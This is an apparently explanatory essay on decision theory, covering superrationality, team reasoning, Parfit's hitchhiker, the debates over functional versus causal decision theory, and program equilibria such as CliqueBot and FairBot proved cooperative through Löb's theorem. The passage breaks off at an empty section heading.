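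Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. None of the cooperators whose reasons he reports had followed his argument. One tossed a coin, one didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting.

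One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then worked out that a defector in such a group would earn about three times as much as a cooperator. His guess was close, since 30% cooperated. Hofstadter complained that Buresh forgot that the others would be calculating too. But Buresh had already used his own inclinations as evidence about the others, so he could learn little more about them from his final choice.

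The result doesn't refute the argument for superrational players, because these players had no assurance that the others were superrational. But it suggests that the argument rarely applies, since even among twenty clever friends of its inventor, not everyone reasoned the way it requires. A superrational player who had known how this group would choose should have defected.

Superrational players don't always have to do the same thing, because they can all follow the same random rule. In the standard dilemma this doesn't help, because players who all follow one rule earn most when they always cooperate. But Hofstadter also announced a lottery in which randomising would have helped a great deal. The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and people could claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 readers had thought seriously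 about it. If each had rolled a die with 6,667 faces and submitted a single entry only if a chosen face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. Instead he received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. More than half claimed a single entry, but 33 people claimed a million each. Fourteen claimed a googolplex, a number with more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe, which made the prize effectively zero.

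The comparison with arithmetic also doesn't show that cooperation is rational. Defenders of defection can agree that all rational players will make the same move, and say that they will all defect because defection dominates. Hofstadter needs to add that players may work out which move is rational by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects. Arithmetic has no such step, since a child can't make 49 the right answer by reflecting that everyone would be happier with it. FDT allows something like this comparison of worlds, but CDT doesn't, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept the addition.

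### Whether rational players must reason alike

King's *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the argument to any two rational players who each know the other is rational. Both face the same game, so the rational move must be the same for both. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and since both players prefer mutual cooperation, they will cooperate.

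King begins with an exact copy and argues that giving it different hair or tastes in food would change nothing, as long as it still made decisions about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. In King's view, two rational players are copies of each other in this respect. The match needn't be perfect. If the possible prison terms are 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, and each year is equally bad, cooperating is better when the chance that both players make the same choice is above 75%.

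The point about hair is right, but two players can both be rational without deciding in the same way. In a counterexample from one reader of the post, King writes a rational program that cooperates with other rational programs. The reader copies it and adds one line that makes the copy defect against King's original. The two programs behave identically in every other situation. When they play each other, the original cooperates and gets 0, while the altered copy defects and gets 5. If the original is rational, it is hard to see why the altered copy isn't, since it differs only by scoring higher.

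King replied that the players in this problem can inspect each other fully. The original would see the added line and defect, so the altered copy would get 1 instead of 3, and adding the line would be irrational. This is a good reply if the programs can read each other. But then the players cooperate because each can check what the other will do, not because rational minds are all alike. In the usual dilemma, players know the payoffs and may know that the other player is rational, but they can't inspect the other's decision procedure.

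Symmetric payoffs don't guarantee that both players will cooperate, because mutual defection is symmetric too, and two players with the same payoffs may have different beliefs about each other. The argument is also circular. What it is rational to do depends on what the other player is like, so we can't describe the other player merely as "rational" and then use that description to work out what rational players do. King's conclusion is much more plausible for two players who know they use the same decision procedure.

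### Asking what "we" should do

Some philosophers and economists explain cooperation through team reasoning, in which a player asks what "we" want and what she should do to help bring it about, rather than what she wants and how to get it. She looks for the combination of moves that is best for the group and, if there is only one, plays her part in it. In the standard dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff, so she cooperates.

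The best case for team reasoning comes from a simpler game called Hi-Lo, in which the players have no conflict at all. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, uses these payoffs:

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Almost everyone chooses High, but it is hard to explain why a player who reasons only about her own best reply should do so. High is best if the other player chooses High, and Low is best if he chooses Low. If she knows that he is rational, she can infer only that he will choose High if he expects her to, and he can infer only the same about her. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, and best-reply reasoning alone does not give the players a way to select the better one.

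She might give him an even chance of choosing either move. High would then average 3 and Low 1.5. Colman objects that a rational opponent would follow this reasoning and choose High for certain, which contradicts the even chance. She therefore can't keep her original belief, but her new belief supports High even more strongly. The more serious problem is that nothing required her to start with an even chance. If she had started by giving him less than a 1/3 chance of choosing High, the same reasoning would have led both players to Low.

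Caring about the other player can make cooperation the best move in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help in Hi-Lo. The players in Hi-Lo always get the same payoff, so a player who wants to maximise the total faces payoffs of 12 and 6 instead of 6 and 3. Similarity does help, because if the other player makes the same move as you with probability p, High averages 6p and Low averages 3p. High is therefore better for any p above zero, and both superrational players and team reasoners choose it.

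In the dilemma, team reasoning is riskier than superrationality. If one player cooperates and the other defects, their combined payoff is 5, compared with 2 if both defect. A player who wants only the highest total will therefore cooperate even with someone she knows will defect, and get 0. In Michael Bacharach's version of the theory, whether a player reasons as part of a team depends partly on how likely the others are to do the same, which gives her some protection.

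Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, tested whether people reason this way. They gave 81 people, mostly students, five games with three moves per player and real money at stake. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that paid both players more but gave at least one of them a reason to switch moves.

| Game | Chose the move that was best for the pair | Chose the equilibrium move |
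|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% |
| 2 | 57% | 40% |
| 3 | 56% | 5% |
| 4 | 86% | 7% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% |

More people chose the team move than the equilibrium move in every game, though the difference was clearly significant only in games 1, 3 and 4. Game 5 is the most relevant here because it is the only one in which the equilibrium move dominates the others. Nobody chose the third move, and the other two form a prisoner's dilemma that pays £9 for exploiting a cooperator, £8 for mutual cooperation, £7 for mutual defection and £5 for being exploited. People split almost evenly between those two moves.

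In each game, between 76% and 88% of those who chose the team move expected their partner to choose it too. Team reasoning predicts this, but it would also be true if people assumed that others think as they do.

The same people also made choices described as everyday situations. When two friends were collecting money for charity, 59% chose the option that was best for the pair and 35% the option that was best for themselves. When two neighbours were entering a prize draw, the figures were 23% and 54%. Choosing the best option for the pair cost £1 in both cases, but it gave the partner an extra £2 in the charity story and an extra £4 in the prize draw, so people were less willing to make the sacrifice where it did more good. People evidently think as "we" more readily in some situations than in others, and a player who reasons this way has to guess how her partner sees the situation.

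Colman and Bacharach proposed a rival explanation, Stackelberg reasoning, that keeps to individual goals. A player chooses as if her partner could foresee her move and would make the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo, she then expects 6 from High and 3 from Low, so she chooses High. Colman describes this as a form of evidential decision theory. But in the prisoner's dilemma it recommends defecting, because her partner's best reply to either move is to defect, so she would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Assuming that a partner will foresee her move and serve his own interests is very different from assuming that he will make the same move as her.

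In an experiment that Colman and Stirk reported in 1998, 100 people played twelve games with two moves each. In the nine games where Stackelberg reasoning gives a definite answer, including the prisoner's dilemma, between 78% and 98% of choices in each game agreed with it, so at least 78% of players must have defected in the dilemma. Results like these make it hard to believe that most people reason as a team whenever it would benefit the group.

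### Games that are not symmetric

Hofstadter's method needs a symmetric game, since two players with different options can't make "the same move". Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, replaces similarity with prediction. The method covers games in which players don't randomise and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. It works by elimination:

1. Find the most that each player can guarantee herself, whatever the other does.
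2. Cross out every outcome that gives either player less than this.
3. Work out the guarantees again, counting only the outcomes that are left, and repeat until one outcome or none remains.

In the standard dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. This rules out both outcomes in which someone gets 0, because a player who foresaw such an outcome would have defected. In the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 3 and defecting only 1, which rules out mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

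The same steps work in this game, where the players have different payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by playing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by playing Right. Only Top–Left, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Right give both players at least that much. Among these outcomes, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only Top–Left remains. Both players do better at Top–Left than at the game's Nash equilibrium, Bottom–Right, where the row player gets 5 and the column player gets 6.

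However, if the column player is going to play Left, the row player could get 7 instead of 6 by switching to Bottom. Fourny rules this out by assuming that each player predicts the other correctly and would still have done so if the other had chosen differently. If the row player had chosen Bottom, the column player would have foreseen it and avoided Left, because he would have got nothing by playing it. A causal theorist would reject this assumption for players in separate rooms, because one player's move can't affect the other's.

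Even with perfect prediction, the method sometimes leaves no outcome. Of the 12 million games with three moves per player that Fourny tried, about 9 million had a surviving outcome. When an outcome survives, it is the only one, and no other outcome is better for both players. But one player may still get less than at the Nash equilibrium.

Fourny points out that players will behave this way if they believe they predict each other perfectly, even if they don't. Such a belief could explain why some people cooperate, but a player who wrongly believes that a maximiser can foresee her move will cooperate and get 0.

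## Parfit's hitchhiker: promises that no longer pay when they fall due

A person may be rewarded for a choice before she makes it, if someone else predicts the choice correctly and acts on the prediction. In the best-known case, devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride to town, on condition that she withdraws some money there and hands it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. The hitchhiker cares only about her life and her money, so neither gratitude nor the promise itself gives her a reason to pay.

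In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the fee at $1,000, say the hitchhiker's life is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000 to her, and assume the driver catches 99% of lies. Suppose also that the driver believes 99% of the people who really would pay, and that dying counts as 0. The hitchhiker's prospects then depend on whether she would pay once in town.

| | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Average |
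|---|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | $999,000 | $0 | $989,010 |
| **She would keep the money** | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

On these figures, hitchhikers who would pay do $979,010 better on average than those who wouldn't. They come out ahead whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, so her predictions need to be only slightly better than chance.

Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying costs her $1,000 and brings her nothing, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends keeping the money. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends this, because she already knows that she is safe, and learning that she had paid could only be bad news. If she foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her there.

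### The best plan and the best later act

The hitchhiker's aims never change. She would most like to ride to town and keep her money, but she would much rather ride and pay than stay in the desert. She can't count on getting a ride without paying, so her best plan is to pay once she reaches town. When she gets there, keeping the money best serves the same aims. If she follows a procedure that picks the best act at each moment, she therefore fails to carry out her own best plan.

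The same thing can happen without a predictor. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) retells a case by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, and that loss is worth −10 to her.

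Taking one piece can't change whether Eve takes infinitely many, so she always does better to take the piece in front of her. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and kept her place in Eden.

### Binding yourself

A hitchhiker who could sign an enforceable contract in the desert would do so, and CDT would recommend it. Eve would likewise benefit from binding herself to stop. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that decision theory isn't at fault in such cases. In their view, rational people who can't bind themselves do badly in some situations.

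Meacham rejects this defence. A problem in which you can bind yourself contains extra options, so it is a different problem, and good advice there doesn't make up for bad advice here. Omniscience would be useful too, but we don't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who lack it. He accepts that nobody should blame a theory for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. But some rules do avoid it. One of them is to act as you would have bound yourself to act, whether or not you ever did. It scores a whole plan, which specifies what to do in every decision problem that might arise:

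C(plan) = sum over possible histories w of P₀(w given the plan) × u₀(w)

Here P₀ and u₀ are the probabilities and values a person started with. What she learns later can affect what she does, because a plan can prescribe different acts for different information, but it doesn't change which plan is best. The hitchhiker's best plan includes paying, so she pays, even if she never made a vow or thought about deserts before.

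Meacham admits that the rule also has odd results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if he goes. The best plan is to go and not drink, so the rule recommends going. Standard decision theory recommends staying home, because it takes account of what he would actually do at the bar. Meacham concludes only that losses like Eve's count against standard decision theory, which might still be the best theory overall.

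### Rational irrationality and the toxin puzzle

Parfit held that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally, as when a man takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. On this view, the hitchhiker should make herself someone who will pay, if she can, even though paying will still be irrational.

William MacAskill defends a similar view but thinks the phrase "rational irrationality" is inaccurate, because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he says that the disposition is rational and the resulting act is not. He proposes judging acts, characters and rules by their causal effects. A causal theorist can then say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that a cooperator is often the right sort of person to be.

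The hitchhiker has no drug to take, but perhaps she could simply decide to pay. In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that tests this idea. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will reach your account tomorrow morning, and you can keep it even if you don't drink. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis, or a side bet that would make you lose money by not drinking.

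By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. They also need a reason to do the thing they intend.

If Kavka is right, a hitchhiker who thinks it would be irrational to pay can't sincerely promise to do so unless she expects to be irrational in town. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay in defence of FDT, uses a similar thought to argue that keeping to the plan may be rational. Someone who can't force or fool herself may be able to get the reward only by deciding that the later sacrifice is rational. But a belief can be useful and false, so the argument explains why people might want it to be rational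 to pay without showing that it is.

### Resolute choice

Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the hitchhiker has a reason to pay even after she has been rescued. A resolute person treats having adopted the best plan as a reason to carry it out, even when another act would now serve her better. She can sincerely intend to pay the driver, or to drink the toxin, because she will still have that reason when the time comes.

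The usual argument for being resolute is that resolute people do better by their own standards. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that in cases of temptation, where someone's preferences shift for a while, this argument fails if we judge acts by preferences between outcomes, as its supporters do. If we judge acts by more basic desires instead, a passing preference may misrepresent those desires. When it does, someone who resists temptation is serving her desires in the ordinary way and needs no special rule about plans. This doesn't help the hitchhiker, because she has wanted to keep her $1,000 all along.

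*A Trilemma* instead imagines an argument between a person's earlier and later selves. The later self says there is no point in giving anything up, because the reward has already arrived or failed to arrive. The earlier self says that she will almost certainly get the reward if the later self can be relied on to give something up. Since they are the same person, and favouring the earlier perspective makes her better off in general, the essay asks why the later perspective should automatically win. A causal theorist can answer that the later self is the one making the choice, and that she knows more.

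### How functional decision theory pays the driver

Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches the same act without appealing to any earlier resolution. Standing at the cash machine, an FDT hitchhiker reasons as follows:

1. She asks what her decision rule should return when its input is "I am in town and the driver is waiting to be paid".
2. She works out what depends on the answer. Her act does, and so does the driver's judgement of her.
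3. She supposes that the rule returns "pay". The driver would then have had a 99% chance of believing her, so this output is worth $989,010 on average.
4. She supposes that the rule returns "keep the money". The driver would then have had a 99% chance of catching the lie, so this output is worth $10,000.
5. She pays.

According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Academian and Heighn, 2022), while the hitchhiker talks to the driver, she predicts her own later choice by running a model of how she decides, and the driver reads the result in her face. The second step can therefore hold even though the driver reads faces and doesn't run the hitchhiker's decision rule.

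The three theories score an act in different ways:

EDT: expected value, given that she is in town and does the act

CDT: expected value, given that she is in town, if her act were changed and only its effects changed with it

FDT: expected value, if her rule's output for the input "in town" were changed and everything that depends on that output changed with it

EDT and CDT use the fact that she is in town to rule out the possibility that the driver left her in the desert. FDT uses it only to identify which output of her decision procedure is in question. FDT therefore keeps the possibility of her dying in the desert in the calculation even after she has escaped it. Almost every objection to FDT's advice in cases like this targets that step.

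Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. They describe FDT as a generalisation of the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and they name Gauthier and Meacham among those with related ideas.

### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. In this version, both boxes are transparent, and one always holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1 million in the other if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind if you see both boxes full. The million corresponds to the rescue and the $1,000 to the fee.

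If you see two full boxes, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, while CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. People who would leave the $1,000 average $990,010, assuming they take it when the other box is empty, and people who would take both boxes average $11,000.

Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these intuitions depend on how the stories are told. In the hitchhiker case, people picture dying in the desert and cheating a rescuer, while in Newcomb's problem they picture money left in a box. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the two cases differently, but it doesn't show which intuition to give up.

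Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational person never expects free information to make her worse off. But *A Trilemma* calculates that in the ordinary Newcomb problem, with a near-perfect predictor, an evidential agent would pay up to $998,999 to avoid learning what the predictor had done. If she knew, she would take both boxes, and she expects people who take both to get $1,000. An FDT agent has no reason to pay, because she would leave the $1,000 behind either way.

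But Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. They say that people who think they could see the million and still take both boxes will almost always find an empty box, and that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents."

### Refusing a blackmailer

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and threatens only those people. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive the threat. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the victim has already been threatened and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

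FDT advises refusing to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer is almost infallible. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer misjudges a fraction e of the people who would pay and the same fraction of those who would refuse. People who would pay lose (1 − e) × $1 on average, and people who would refuse lose e × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million, so FDT would recommend paying the dollar to most real blackmailers. If the blackmailer demanded $100,000 instead, refusing would be better for any e below about 9%.

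Schwarz also questions whether FDT's followers do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT's followers do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. One reader replied that we should count those, since an FDT agent will rarely find herself in the losing position. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he would compare the theories' results across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. Selfish causal agents generally do better on that test, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it was the better one.

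In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable, although he already exists. The reader objected that if every father in the line had reasoned this way, the chain would have no beginning. But Schwarz's story requires only one father who probably used FDT.

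Schwarz proposes getting the benefits of refusing blackmail by changing what people want. A causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Similarly, a hitchhiker who would feel worse about cheating her rescuer than about losing $1,000 will pay. This is probably how most people manage to be trustworthy. But it doesn't help someone without such feelings decide what to do, and Schwarz's causal agent would still take both transparent boxes. He replies that such problems practically never arise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats them as more common in ordinary life, since trying to model how another person decides is much like judging that person by reputation.

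### The bomb

In MacAskill's case, the penalty for following a policy is a painful death instead of a $1,000 loss. You must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she simulated you and expected you to take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the left, she would have left it empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she has left a note telling you all this. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

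FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. As a policy, this has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death, while the opposite policy almost certainly costs you $100. The first policy is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that if you know exactly what each option will lead to, you should choose the best one, and that any acceptable decision theory must respect this principle.

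FDT's recommendation depends on what the predictor simulated, which MacAskill did not specify. As one reader noted, the simulated chooser may not have seen a bomb. In that case, your response to a bomb did not affect the prediction, and even a policy-based theory recommends paying the $100. The disagreement arises only if the predictor simulated your response to a bomb.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should come with a way of reliably putting people into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does from that starting point. Hardly anyone who would take the left-hand box ever meets the bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) makes the same point with a comparison from another reader. We don't call passengers fools for boarding a plane that crashes, because we judge their choice by what they knew at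 the time. The comparison is inexact, though, because the person who takes the left-hand box has already read a note warning that the bomb is in it.

Some defenders say you can't be sure you aren't the predictor's simulation, in which case taking the left-hand box would save the real you $100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), answers that he knows he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A reader responded that if you can tell yourself apart from the simulation, the difference could affect your choice, so the simulation wouldn't reliably predict what you do.

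Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep and a predictor wakes only those who, thirty years later, will painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. Under FDT, those who wake should cut off a leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but the loss is greater and nobody receives anything. Anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is a sense of owing the driver something, but the hitchhiker as described has no such feeling.

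Gauthier's later view is a compromise. According to *A Trilemma*, he thought it rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than never having made it. The hitchhiker pays, since without the commitment she would be dead. The person facing the bomb takes the right-hand box and loses $100, which seems a small price. But a blackmail victim with this policy would also pay, because keeping a commitment to refuse would ruin him, and without it he would have lost only $1. A blackmailer who foresees this will threaten him, so the compromise loses FDT's advantage against blackmail.

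The July 2026 proposal *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to end the dispute by separating two subjects. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit now to doing whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. Someone who makes this commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and burns to death, while admitting that these acts are irrational.

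This proposal comes close to Parfit's position, and it faces Kavka's problem, because the commitment is worthless if the person who makes it will drop it at the cash machine. The reply is that people already do something similar when they resolve to get up early and then do so without wanting to. The proposal leaves open, as an empirical question, whether anyone could keep such a resolution in front of a bomb.

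### What depends on a decision rule

The critics' other main complaint is that FDT often gives no definite advice. FDT requires agents to suppose that their decision rule gives a different output, but the rule is a mathematical function, so this is like supposing that a correct sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. But they reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures being true or false, even though one of the two possibilities must be contradictory. Schwarz answers that mathematicians who suppose something impossible derive contradictions from it. With that method, an FDT agent could derive any conclusion about the second box, including that it would be full and that it would be empty.

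MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same rule. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. If the foreigners read the sign as we do, their calculator computes something different from ours. If they read it the opposite way, it computes the same thing. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators depend on the same underlying function, however people read the signs. This is a good answer for calculators, but it is less clear what to say about a predictor who knows someone well and reasons about her quite differently from how she reasons about herself.

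MacAskill also notes that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision rule. If Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor could do well by asking where people came from. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT then recommends two-boxing. But one-boxers in that game would still end up richer, so anyone who adopted FDT because it makes people rich has to explain why that isn't a reason to one-box there.

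Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no advice in any standard case, because its central calculation has no agreed meaning. Readers answered that CDT has a similar gap, since it depends on what would happen if you acted differently, and philosophers have no agreed account of that either. CDT's gap is smaller, though. Causal theorists mostly agree about what CDT recommends in everyday cases, while supporters of FDT can disagree about whether a similar but not identical twin shares their rule.

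*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, uses a series of cases to try to locate the disagreement. The first replaces the gene in the herb case with a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and almost everyone thinks it rational to smoke. In the second, the lesion works by changing the decision rule that people use. The last is Newcomb's problem. The paper argues that FDT should recommend smoking in the second case too, since it doesn't matter to you what other people with the same rule decide. Anyone who accepts this but one-boxes in Newcomb's problem has to say which later change makes the difference. FDT's supporters would say it is adding a predictor who models how you decide.

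### What each theory gives up

CDT has drawbacks too, even when nobody needs rescuing or makes a promise. *A Trilemma* adapts a game by the philosopher Jack Spencer with three closed boxes. The third always holds $40. If a reliable predictor expects you to take it, he puts $50 in each of the other two. Otherwise he puts $100 in whichever of those two he expects you not to take, and nothing in the other.

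The first two boxes always hold $100 between them, so whatever a causal agent believes about the prediction, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more. She therefore never takes the $40, and the predictor almost always leaves her with nothing. Now suppose that, before he makes his prediction, she can accept $10 to stay out of the game. She accepts because she foresees how she would play. Yet she could have entered the game and taken the $40, and only her own later choice would have prevented it.

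The essay argues that each theory has to reject a plausible principle. CDT rejects the principle that you shouldn't accept $10 when you could certainly get $40 by choosing it later. EDT rejects the principle that you should prefer an option before you learn anything if you would prefer it whatever you learned about things you can't affect. FDT rejects MacAskill's principle that you should take the better of two outcomes when you are certain of both.

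A causal theorist might try to keep the first principle by resolving in advance to take the $40. But she would then have to take the third box even when she believed another was worth more. If a good plan can justify that choice, it can also justify paying the driver.

In the hitchhiker's case, no rule can both always pick the best act and make its follower the kind of person who does best. If she would keep her money once in town, the driver leaves her to die 99 times in 100, and she gets both the ride and the money only when the driver misjudges her. If she would pay, she almost certainly lives, but she then hands over $1,000 that she could safely have kept.

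## Programs that read each other before they play

Constrained maximisers have to guess what kind of player they face, and they sometimes guess wrong. Computer programs can avoid guessing because one program can take another's source code, the full text of its instructions, as input. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the usual payoffs for the two moves.

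R. Preston McAfee described a game like this in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz named the solution in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player could earn more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

A causal maximiser has no objection to cooperating in this way. Her program is an input to the other player's, so her choice of program can change his program's move. She also can't go back on her choice, because the program makes the move for her.

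### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers call this program CliqueBot. Two players who both submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the two texts differ and CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and can't sign a contract.

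CliqueBot needs its own source code to make the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that nobody has to supply it, because programmers can write quines, which are programs that reproduce their own source code.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares the programs' texts and ignores their behaviour. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed in Filan's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), gives the example of two people who write the program independently, one of whom types an extra space. Because the texts differ, both programs defect and the players get 1 each. The same thing happens if one player writes the rule in reverse order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Players can avoid this by agreeing on an exact text, but they have to meet beforehand to do so. *Robust Cooperation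 in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could simulate how the other program would play against it, then make the same move. But if both programs work this way, each simulation starts another and neither program ever moves.

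Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

Nobody can exploit FairBot if Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, since FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They cooperate if there is a proof that they will and defect if there isn't, so both outcomes seem consistent.

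The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that settles the question. For any statement C, if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can prove C itself. Vladimir Slepnev first applied this to FairBot, where C is the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose C is provable. Then there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and a proof that the second cooperates with the first.
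2. Each FairBot searches through all proofs, so each finds the one it needs and cooperates. C is therefore true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on how the two programs work, so Peano Arithmetic can prove that if C is provable, C is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove C.
5. A proof of C therefore exists. Both FairBots find what they need, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem turns a conditional statement into an unconditional one, which can look like a trick. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which arithmetic allows. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then C is true", and assume Peano Arithmetic proves "if C is provable, then C is true".

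1. Suppose S is provable. Then Peano Arithmetic can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining S with the fact that S is provable gives C, so C is provable too.
2. By the assumption, if C is provable, it is true. So if S is provable, C is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly the sentence S, so this argument has proved S.
4. Since S is provable, step 2 gives C.

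Peano Arithmetic can carry out each of these steps, so it can prove C. The proof is a finite argument about what would happen if a proof of C existed, and both programs can find it. There is no infinite regress, because the proof doesn't trace each FairBot's analysis of the other's analysis.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes a shorter argument for cooperation that uses a slightly different kind of agent and doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself. In this argument, a group is trustworthy if it would cooperate given a proof that it cooperates, and its members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy. If there were a proof that the group cooperates, there would also be a proof that it is trustworthy, so its members would cooperate. The group is therefore trustworthy, and because this reasoning proves that it is, its members cooperate.

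Two players who submit FairBot are in equilibrium, because FairBot can't be exploited and no opponent can get more than 3 from it. The players don't have to agree on the exact source code, and their programs can even be in different programming languages. LaVictoire, Christiano and Herreshoff (2014) stress this advantage over earlier solutions, which required identical or nearly identical programs.

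### Searches that have to stop

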